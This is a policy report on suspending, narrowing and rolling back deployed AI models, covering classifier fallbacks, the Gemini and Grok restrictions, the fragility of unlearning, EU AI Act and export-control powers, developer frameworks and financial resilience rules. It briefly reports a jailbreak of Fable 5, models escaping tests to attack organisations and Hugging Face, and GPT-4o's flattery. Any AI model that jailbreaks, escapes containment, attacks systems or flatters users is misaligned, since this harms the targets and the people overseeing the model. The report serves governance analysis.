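Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's own apps switch to an Opus model automatically, but API customers have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code along with the reason the model stopped, and an application that checks only for error codes will treat this as a finished answer. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, so one false alarm can affect hours of work. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

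A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief also complained that common terms in defensive work frequently triggered the fallback, and said this happened significantly more often in testing than the roughly 5% false-positive rate Anthropic had reported.

### How Anthropic narrowed the restrictions

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what its biology classifier should allow, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that these changes had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The company argued that without a broad classifier, it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

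Anthropic narrowed the cybersecurity restrictions in the next version, Fable 5.1. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the June jailbreak had made Fable 5 do.

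Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need the blocked abilities to expanded verification programmes, where they can apply to use Mythos. A developer can thus restore a capability gradually, for more users or more tasks, as its classifiers and vetting improve.

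### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported Google's pause of the image feature on February 22, when the feature was about three weeks old.

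Google switched off only Gemini's ability to generate images of people. The chatbot stayed available, and it could apparently still generate images of other subjects. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Search and from the company's underlying models and other products.

Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Both show how retraining can affect more than its target.

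The pause on images of people covered far more than the faulty ones, since most images of people walking dogs, for example, were fine. But software can recognise a request for a person much more easily than a request for which a diverse group of people would be historically inaccurate. The feature was also so new that few users can have depended on it, so the broad block was probably the sensible choice.

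Bringing back images of people took about six months. On August 28, Google announced that they would return in the coming days with a newer image model, Imagen 3. They came back first for paying and business users, in English, NBC Los Angeles reported. Google still prohibited photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It had also improved its evaluations and had testers try to provoke bad results, according to a statement quoted by Quartz. Because Google replaced the old feature instead of restoring it, the pause lasted as long as it took to build and test the replacement.

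### xAI's restrictions on Grok's image editing

xAI's attempt to restrict its chatbot Grok in January 2026 was much less orderly. People were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Grok was available on the social network X and also through its own app and website, and the restrictions differed between them:

| Where | From January 9 | From January 14 |
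|---|---|---|
| Grok's public replies on X | Images for paying subscribers only | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
| Other image tools on X | Editing still available | Reporters could still edit images |
| Standalone app and website | No new restriction | Tests still produced sexualised images |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on January 9 that the standalone Grok app still made images for users without a subscription. On X, xAI's limit stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok, TechSpot found. Paying users could still make the same images. They are easier to identify because xAI has their payment details, but experts, regulators and victims told Fortune (2026) that this did not solve the problem.

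The second set of measures applied to subscribers too. In a statement quoted by DW, X also said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where generating them is illegal, including in the UK. This restriction covered Grok on X, and the statement didn't mention the standalone site.

Testers soon found gaps. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) reported that free users could still edit images on X, and that journalists at The Verge had produced sexualised edits. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that some safety measures seemed to be in place on X, but that the standalone app and website still appeared to generate such images. Some other users said they could no longer make what they had made before.

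These checks show that xAI at first restricted the function in some of the places where people used it but not in others. They were done within a day or so of the announcement, so they don't show how well the restrictions worked later. A block on the image system that all of these places shared would have been less likely to leave gaps, though it might have stopped more harmless edits.

### Whether erased knowledge comes back

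Machine unlearning tries to remove the capability itself, which remains in the model under any method that leaves the weights unchanged. Under the strict definition in *Position* (2026), an unlearned model should be practically indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model from scratch is usually too expensive, so researchers adjust the existing weights and test whether the capability appears to be gone.

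*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the forgetting lasts. In one experiment, the researchers tried to make a small language model, Yi-6B, forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method trained the model to do worse on this material while penalising changes in its behaviour on other text. Depending on the settings, it lowered accuracy from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. One round of fine-tuning on the same material then brought accuracy back to about 77%.

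The method wasn't very selective either. Accuracy on text the model was supposed to keep fell by 7 to 13 points, almost exactly as much as on the text it was supposed to forget.

Fine-tuning on the forgotten material is the hardest test, and it requires having that material. But the model also recovered some of what it had forgotten, more slowly, when the researchers trained it on other data. When they made many removal requests in a row, performance sometimes collapsed on everything. Further training reversed some of these collapses, but others were permanent. In one case, the model seemed to have permanently lost only what it was meant to lose.

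These were small models, and forgetting an abstract is different from losing the ability to design a pathogen, so the percentages may not carry over. The basic finding is still convincing because other researchers keep finding the same fragility. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, or sentence structure, as a hidden reason why forgotten material returns after harmless training. If that is right, keeping the dangerous subject out of later training data isn't enough to prevent a relapse.

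Outsiders can retrain a model with open weights to restore a removed capability, but they can retrain a hosted model only if the developer offers fine-tuning. A hosted model is more likely to regain the capability through the developer's own next update, possibly without anyone noticing.

A model may also look up information that unlearning removed. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that testing the model alone can't show the information is gone if the system around it has stored memory or document search, or if the developer later updates the model. A developer that relies on unlearning should therefore test the whole product, repeat the tests after each update, and probably keep a classifier running as well. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, finds that most current methods require a choice among practicality,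 completeness and robustness.

### When narrow removal is the wrong choice

Blocking one capability helps only if that capability is the source of the danger. Suppose again, with invented figures, that suspending a model costs $1 billion and averts $10 billion of harm if a warning is correct. Blocking one capability costs $50 million, but the engineers are only 50% sure that it is the cause, so the block averts an average of $5 billion if the warning is correct. Suspension is then the better choice if the warning is more than 19% likely to be correct. If the engineers were 95% sure of the cause, blocking would be better than suspension however credible the warning was. The developer can also suspend the model first and bring it back without the capability once engineers understand the fault, much as Cloudflare took GLM-5.3 offline before it had corrected the configuration.

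Some faults aren't tied to a single function that can be blocked. GPT-4o's flattery could affect a conversation about a business plan or a marriage, and a classifier that judged each answer separately might not flag any of them. OpenAI's change to the system prompt helped for a day, but the company still rolled the model back. Blocking one function also wouldn't fix a model that lies to its users or resists correction, since it could do so in almost any task.

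A capability is hardest to remove when it is both dangerous and useful. Growing a pathogen is part of making a live vaccine, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. *Position* argues that if unwanted data contributed to a useful skill, a model that had truly unlearned the data would lose the skill too, and a method that preserves the skill is only suppressing part of what the model learned.

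When a capability has both legitimate and dangerous uses, a developer can block both, approve individual users, or accept some of the danger. Anthropic blocks much of this kind of work in biology and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development. For a laboratory that wanted to use the model for that work, this is close to a suspension, even though the model is still available to everyone.

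## What laws, contracts and company policies already require

Some rules let a government order a model's withdrawal. Others require those responsible for a model to have the controls needed to withdraw it, and to use them when something is wrong. A few require the organisations that use a model to be able to keep operating without it. One kind of rule can exist without the others. For example, a regulator may be able to order a hospital's diagnostic model off the market even though the supplier can't disable it for one customer and the hospital has no other quick way to read its scans.

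### The EU's power to order a withdrawal

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is a company that puts AI on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The Act also distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which takes a system away from people who already have it. For a hosted model, both probably amount to what earlier sections called suspension. The European Commission publishes the Act's current text, including the amendments that took effect in July 2026.

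Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a provider doesn't comply with the request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. The developer in the earlier example stood to lose $500 million by suspending its model, so a fine of that size would be enough to change its decision.

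The legal standard for a recall is vague. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a danger only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm), but a recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes recall as the most extreme response to a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk. The Commission will presumably use it that way, since EU courts expect its measures to be proportionate.

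The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out its emergency procedure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. It must first make at least an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, so the procedure does not cover a dangerous model whose provider has followed every rule.

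The regulation also lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and the machines that run it, which should help it find out whether a danger is real. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. Under Article 93, the AI Office can talk to the provider before requesting a measure, and the Commission can make binding any safety commitments the provider offers. A developer could use these talks to propose a narrower remedy, such as removing one capability. Neither Article 93 nor the emergency procedure requires the Commission to notify the model's users or estimate how much disruption a withdrawal would cause.

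National authorities have a similar power under Article 79, but it covers AI systems, the finished products that contain the models. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can remove the system from its national market. The measure stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months.

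This power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, but most of the rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 or later. Until then, the power mainly covers banned practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and failures to label AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces those two sets of rules itself when one company provides both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

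Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European regulators can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. Italy's data protection authority used its GDPR powers against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. The GDPR is poorly suited to dealing with a model that helps someone build a weapon, because that danger has little to do with personal data.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

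The European Commission's AI Office may soon open its first formal cases against leading AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

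The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers therefore dispute whether the exemption applies. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power under the Act over a dangerous model before its release.

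The penalty under discussion is a fine. Withdrawing a model from customers might do little about these incidents anyway, because they happened in the developers' own test environments.

### How the US used export controls

The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export control law. The government uses this law to decide which foreign countries, companies and people may receive sensitive American technology. It also treats giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export, which is why the order was about users' nationality.

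According to Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. It showed that the US can suspend a model within hours without a law written for AI. However, export controls are badly suited to a model that is equally dangerous in anyone's hands, because they restrict who may receive a technology and don't set a standard for whether it is safe enough to sell.

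The order also created work for Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may be responsible for a deemed export if its software sends a foreign employee's request to a restricted model, even if the employee didn't choose that model. It advises companies to check their model aliases, routing rules and fallbacks. For example, if an abstraction layer listed Fable 5 as the substitute for another model, requests could have gone to Fable 5 automatically when the other model had an outage. The firm also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced the restricted one. Switching to an approved model still requires a legal review, because the company may have promised its customers a particular model or way of handling data.

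The Pentagon used its power over its own purchases and contractors to remove Claude. That power can end a government's use of a model, but it doesn't take the model away from the public.

### European duties to stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing, critical infrastructure and medical devices. The overseer must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

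The system must then halt "in a safe state". Simply cutting the power can be dangerous. Software that controls water pumps, for instance, might have to hand control back to an operator instead of leaving a valve open. But the duty covers one system in one place. Pressing the button does not withdraw the underlying model from anyone else, and the article does not require the operator to have a replacement.

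Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system it has sold, as appropriate, if it considers or has reason to consider that the system breaks the Act. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. A provider can hardly meet these duties without the technical means to disable or withdraw its system.

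Under Article 26, a deployer too must suspend its use of a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think the system may present such a risk. A hospital could therefore have to turn off a system its staff depend on. The article doesn't require the hospital to prepare for this, and an unprepared hospital has a reason to interpret early warnings optimistically.

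None of these three duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The duties for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the same new dates for the stop button. Companies have more time to build the controls, but customers also have at least another year in which they can come to depend on systems that lack them.

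### The EU's Code of Practice

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the legal obligations this part covers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but Meta refused.

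Signatories to the Code must define in advance how much risk they will accept, then use those criteria to decide whether to proceed with developing, supplying or using a model. They carry out a full assessment before release and monitor the model afterwards. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the Code's possible responses include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Each company sets its own criteria, so the Code gives application makers no common trigger to plan around, and two companies with equally risky models could reach different decisions. Signatories must also describe whether and how input from governments and other outsiders affects the decision to proceed. This would be useful to know before an emergency, because a developer and a government may disagree about what evidence means, as they did over Fable 5.

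### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the clearest proposal to require developers to be able to withdraw a model. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, the developer would have had to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, including modified versions. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown.

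The bill required developers to consider, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not limit that disruption or require shutdown drills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of considering whether people used them in risky settings.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed, has applied since January 1, 2026. It includes no shutdown requirement and does not give the state power to order a model withdrawn. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report these incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

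SB 53 gives companies a legal reason to keep their own promises. A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Developers can change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons for the change. A precise promise therefore carries some legal risk that a vague one avoids, which may discourage companies from stating clearly when they would withdraw a model.

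New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes no requirements until January 1, 2027. An earlier version would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version is closer to California's SB 53 and will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it may help people learn sooner that a model should be withdrawn, but it doesn't make the withdrawal less disruptive.

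### American and Australian guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for replacing, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose performance or results don't match its intended use. This condition covers more than breaches of the law, and would include GPT-4o's flattery, for example, if OpenAI didn't intend it.

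NIST's accompanying playbook suggests that organisations regularly review their plans for backup systems, review the thresholds for switching a system off, and work out how doing so would affect other systems. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds a plan for telling people why a system is being deactivated and what they can use instead. It also recommends testing fallbacks, which may include manual work. This guidance covers much of what the previous sections recommend, but it is voluntary, and each organisation chooses its own thresholds.

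Australia's standard for government agencies is more specific about the engineering. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36* recommends four measures:

- a strategy for rolling out and rolling back AI systems that protects data from corruption
- moving traffic gradually between the old and new versions, so that the new one isn't overwhelmed
- testing and health checks before a service receives traffic
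- a way to return to the last stable version, automatically for critical failures defined in advance and by human decision for others

The four measures are recommendations, since the standard says agencies "should" follow them. Dividing failures this way makes sense because software can react to a crash or a jump in errors within seconds, while a person has to judge whether a strange answer is dangerous. The measures don't include keeping another supplier's model ready in case the developer has retired the last stable version, or proving within a set time that the rollback works.

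### What developers promise to do with a released model

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each. METR compared 12 of these frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set conditions for halting deployment plans. However, developers can more easily keep a promise not to release a model than a promise to withdraw one, because nobody depends on an unreleased model yet.

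| Company | Trigger in its 2025 framework | Promise about a model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model needs stronger safeguards, and even interim ones can't reduce the risk enough | Withdraw it and substitute a less capable model |
| OpenAI | The model reaches a "High" capability threshold before safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No explicit trigger for withdrawal |
| Google DeepMind | Available safeguards may not be enough | Deployment may go on hold |
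| Microsoft | The company finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Pause deployment until safeguards improve |

Anthropic made the most concrete promise. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2025, it said that in such a case it would "de-deploy the model and replace it" with one below the capability threshold. This matches what the previous sections suggest, which is to pair withdrawal with a fallback that should lack the dangerous ability. But the policy set no deadline and didn't specify how much of customers' work the replacement had to preserve. The third version, published in February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pause on its own whenever it can't meet its safety standards. The 2025 promise is therefore better evidence of what a developer can commit to than of what Anthropic would do now.

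OpenAI's rule is about launches. According to METR, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach the High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". One could argue that continuing to serve a model also counts as deploying it, so OpenAI would have to withdraw a released model that turned out to be above the threshold. OpenAI could equally argue that it met the condition at launch and only needs to improve the safeguards.

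The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allows a pause but does not commit the company to one. Microsoft's framework is firmer, but "pause deployment" could mean ending all access or just turning away new customers. The difference could be worth billions of dollars to Microsoft, and a framework meant to guide decisions in an emergency should define the term in advance.

These triggers also concern severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They would probably not have applied to GPT-4o's flattery, Gemini's inaccurate pictures or the faults in Claude Code. Companies decide such cases under ordinary product policies, which are mostly private.

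### What customers' contracts allow

Developers reserve the right to suspend customers without much notice. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms allowed it to suspend a customer for reasons including an attack on the service, a breach of its usage rules or a legal prohibition. OpenAI's business terms that year had a similar clause, which also covered a credible risk of harm to other people. Both companies promised only reasonable efforts to warn the customer.

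The longer notice periods, such as Anthropic's 60 days and OpenAI's six months, apply only to planned retirements, and OpenAI can shorten its own for safety or legal reasons. An application maker should therefore be prepared to lose a model on or before its published retirement date.

Customers can recover little of what a suspension costs them. Anthropic's terms excluded liability for losses from a suspension under its suspension clause. Both companies also limited most claims to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded lost profits. In the first section's example, the maker of the clinical system lost $480,000. If it had paid $50,000 in fees that year, it could recover at most about a tenth of that loss, even if it proved that the developer was at fault. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

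O'Brien and colleagues recommended contracts that clearly permit a developer to withdraw a model, and these terms largely do. They lower the developer's cost of suspending a model, which should make it more willing to do so. But because customers bear most of the loss, the developer also has less financial reason to limit the disruption.

### Financial rules on surviving the loss of a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 17, 2025. It covers digital services in general, almost certainly including hosted AI models. If a service supports a critical or important function, the company needs an exit plan that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its clients.

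The exit plan has to identify alternatives and explain how to move the work and data to them. The company must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. A bank that uses a model to screen payments for fraud, for example, could run real examples through a second model, check that it still catches enough fraud, and time the switch.

The contract has to provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves to a replacement, but developers' standard terms let them suspend it immediately. A bank can negotiate a transition period for a commercial dispute or a model's retirement, but a supplier can't promise to keep serving a model that a government has ordered it to switch off. The exit plan therefore also has to cover losing the model with no transition period.

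DORA also covers concentration risk, the danger of relying too heavily on one supplier. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the company must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the company already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one. A list of suppliers won't always show that several products depend on the same AI model. For example, a bank might buy a customer service assistant, a coding tool and a fraud checker from three companies that all use the same Claude model. If that model were suspended, the bank could lose all three products on the same day, so it needs to ask each supplier which model it uses.

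EU authorities can also supervise technology suppliers that are critical to the whole financial sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities may therefore supervise the cloud company that hosts a model but not the company that developed it.

Britain has a comparable regime for "critical third parties", which are suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The rules came into force on January 1, 2025. A designated supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service and test whether it can stay within that level in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also plan for ending the service in an orderly way, whatever the reason, and for transferring it to another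 supplier where possible. The regime mainly requires the supplier, rather than its customers, to ensure that a service can be withdrawn without excessive harm.

British banks and insurers must set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before it causes intolerable harm to customers or the financial system. Since March 31, 2025, they have had to be able to stay within that tolerance. For example, a bank might decide that customers can go without payments for no more than a day. It then has to test whether it could restore payments within that day if it lost the model that screens them.

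### Which rules require a tested limit on disruption

Only the financial rules combine a limit on disruption with a duty to test whether the organisation can stay within it:

| Rule | Type | Status in December 2026 | Tested limit on disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 79 and 93 | Power to order withdrawal | In force | No |
| GDPR processing bans | Power to order withdrawal | In force | No |
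| US export controls | Power to order withdrawal | In force | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 20 and 26 | Duty to be able to withdraw | From December 2027 | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Duty to be able to withdraw | Voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53 | Duty to be able to withdraw (publish a plan) | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty to be able to withdraw (publish a plan) | From January 2027 | No |
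| NIST framework | Duty to be able to withdraw | Voluntary | No |
| Australian standard | Duty to be able to withdraw | Recommended for agencies | No |
| UK critical third parties | Duty to be able to withdraw | Designated suppliers only | Yes |
| DORA | Duty to survive withdrawal | In force | Partly |
| UK impact tolerances | Duty to survive withdrawal | In force | Yes |

DORA sets no common time limit for exit plans, but it requires companies to set a recovery time for each function and test their continuity plans at least once a year. Together, these requirements come close to a tested time limit.

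In all three financial regimes, the company chooses its own limit and the regulator can challenge it. This is probably unavoidable, because a company may be able to manage for a week without a meeting summariser but not for a day without a fraud checker. However, a company can also choose a generous limit that it already knows it can meet.

Tests of how a bank would cope with losing a service usually start from an accident, such as a failed data centre, after which everyone wants the service back as soon as possible. When a model is dangerous, the service has to stay off, and the bank may also have to avoid other models with the same flaw. A bank that has only tested moving to the same model on another cloud host would therefore fail a test involving a dangerous model, even though it would pass one involving a failed data centre.

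Outside finance, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, gives hospitals and energy companies a more general duty to plan for continuity. It doesn't set a maximum outage for the loss of an AI model or require them to test how they would operate without one. The clinic in the first section's example could therefore meet this duty without ever having tried to run without the clinical system that accounted for most of the loss.

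## Whether reversibility should be a condition of deployment

A government could apply a test like the financial ones before an AI model enters a critical use, meaning one whose interruption could seriously harm people. The model's developer or user would have to show that they could withdraw it within a set time and keep the disruption below a set limit. An ambulance service, for example, might have to show that it can stop using a model within 15 minutes and still reach 95% of urgent calls on time.

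There are weaker and stronger versions of this requirement:

- Weak: a written plan. The organisation names the people who can order a withdrawal, the steps they would take and what would replace the model.
- Middle: a tested drill. The organisation switches the model off, at least for part of its work, and measures what happens.
- Strong: a proven substitute. The organisation may not deploy the model until something else has done the same critical work to an agreed standard.

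A rollback plan takes little effort to write, but it can be wrong without anyone noticing. For example, it might name a fallback model that stopped working with the application's prompts six months ago, which a drill would reveal. A strong version of the reversibility condition could prevent the deployment of a useful model because no other model can do what it does.

Most new uses start with a substitute, which is whatever the organisation did before. An ambulance service that has just adopted a model still has dispatchers who recently worked without it. Two years later, some of them will have left and the rest will be out of practice. The strong version of the condition is therefore easiest to meet on the first day, so a single test before deployment isn't enough.

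### Advocates and critics

Support is easier to find for parts of this idea than for the whole. In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reported that Hasan Ahmad of the US health system Parkview Health and other health technology leaders now design an AI tool's kill switch before launch. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) pointed out that a kill switch can itself disrupt work around the world. Organisations therefore also need a plan for a shutdown. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to governments, which will probably be too late to respond proportionately if they start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable.

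AI companies disagree about who should be able to reverse a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two plans published eight days apart. Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the heads of both companies and of Google DeepMind want regulation soon but differ on how much power the US government should have. Even a regulator with the power to reverse a deployment might hesitate to do so if hospitals depended on the model.

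In *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) argues that the kill switch is obsolete and favours containment. This is somewhat persuasive for agents, since switching off a model doesn't undo what it has already done in other systems. But an incident is hard to contain while the model that caused it keeps acting.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises three emergency measures proposed by California and Congress in November 2026, none of which is law yet. It warns that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence without making clear what evidence would trigger it, who could act, or whether anyone had tested the procedure. This is a good argument for requiring drills, whatever one thinks of the emergency powers.

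### What the option to withdraw is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the economics behind the proposal by studying wild land. Developing the land is irreversible, but preserving it for now keeps both choices open. If people will learn more about the land's value later, preserving it has an extra benefit, called option value. Someone who ignores the chance to learn will develop too much land too early.

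*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn, found in the mountains of Mexico, that might help breeders produce a cheaper crop. It puts the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.1 billion and that of preserving it at $0.8 billion. The option value is still $328 million, so development is worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. This holds even if the decision-maker is not risk-averse.

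The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose a hospital group can deploy one that brings $10 million of benefits a year. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw that does $40 million of harm a year, for a net loss of $30 million. After one year, everyone learns whether the flaw exists. On average, the model is worth $2 million in the first year (80% of $10 million minus 20% of $30 million). Over two years, the group has three choices, all with invented figures:

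- Deploy now with no way back. This is worth $2 million a year, or $4 million.
- Wait a year, then deploy only if there is no flaw. This is worth 80% of $10 million, or $8 million.
- Deploy now and withdraw the model if it turns out to be flawed. This is worth $2 million in the first year and $8 million in the second, or $10 million.

The last figure holds only if withdrawal is free. If it costs $10 million, the group has a 20% chance of paying that, which lowers the value to $8 million, the same as waiting. If withdrawal costs more than $30 million, the group loses less by leaving the flawed model running for the second year.

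A reversibility requirement has to limit the disruption a rollback causes as well as the time it takes. Engineers may be able to switch a model off in five minutes, but that doesn't help if switching it off does more damage than the model's flaw. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the term "practically irreversible" for changes that no motivated group could undo, and notes that a technology can cause such changes when people's lives come to depend on it.

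### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, with greater damage the more capable it has become. If the disaster happens, some sectors that use the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster leads society to consider one less likely.

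A sector should adopt the new technology when:

immediate gain > μ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes the damage from the disaster and the output the old technology would have produced.

Because μ falls over time, adoption should start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up later. In one illustration, μ starts at 20% and η is 50%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should be slower in the second case because faster growth also increases the damage that a disaster would do.

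Reversibility makes a large difference. Putting an η of 5% into the same formula shortens the time to full adoption to about 15 years in the slower-growth case and 24 in the faster one. These figures aren't useful as forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. But a lower η clearly shortens the time to adoption, because η multiplies the entire expected loss.

"Switching back" in this model means returning to the old technology, so a second AI model with the same flaw wouldn't reduce η.

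In the economic model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a tax on use, and the ideal tax is proportional to η, the chance that a sector will be unable to reverse its deployment. A sector that halved this chance would pay half as much tax, so companies would have a reason to make their deployments reversible without the government having to ban any. However, the regulator would need to estimate the damage and the probabilities for each sector.

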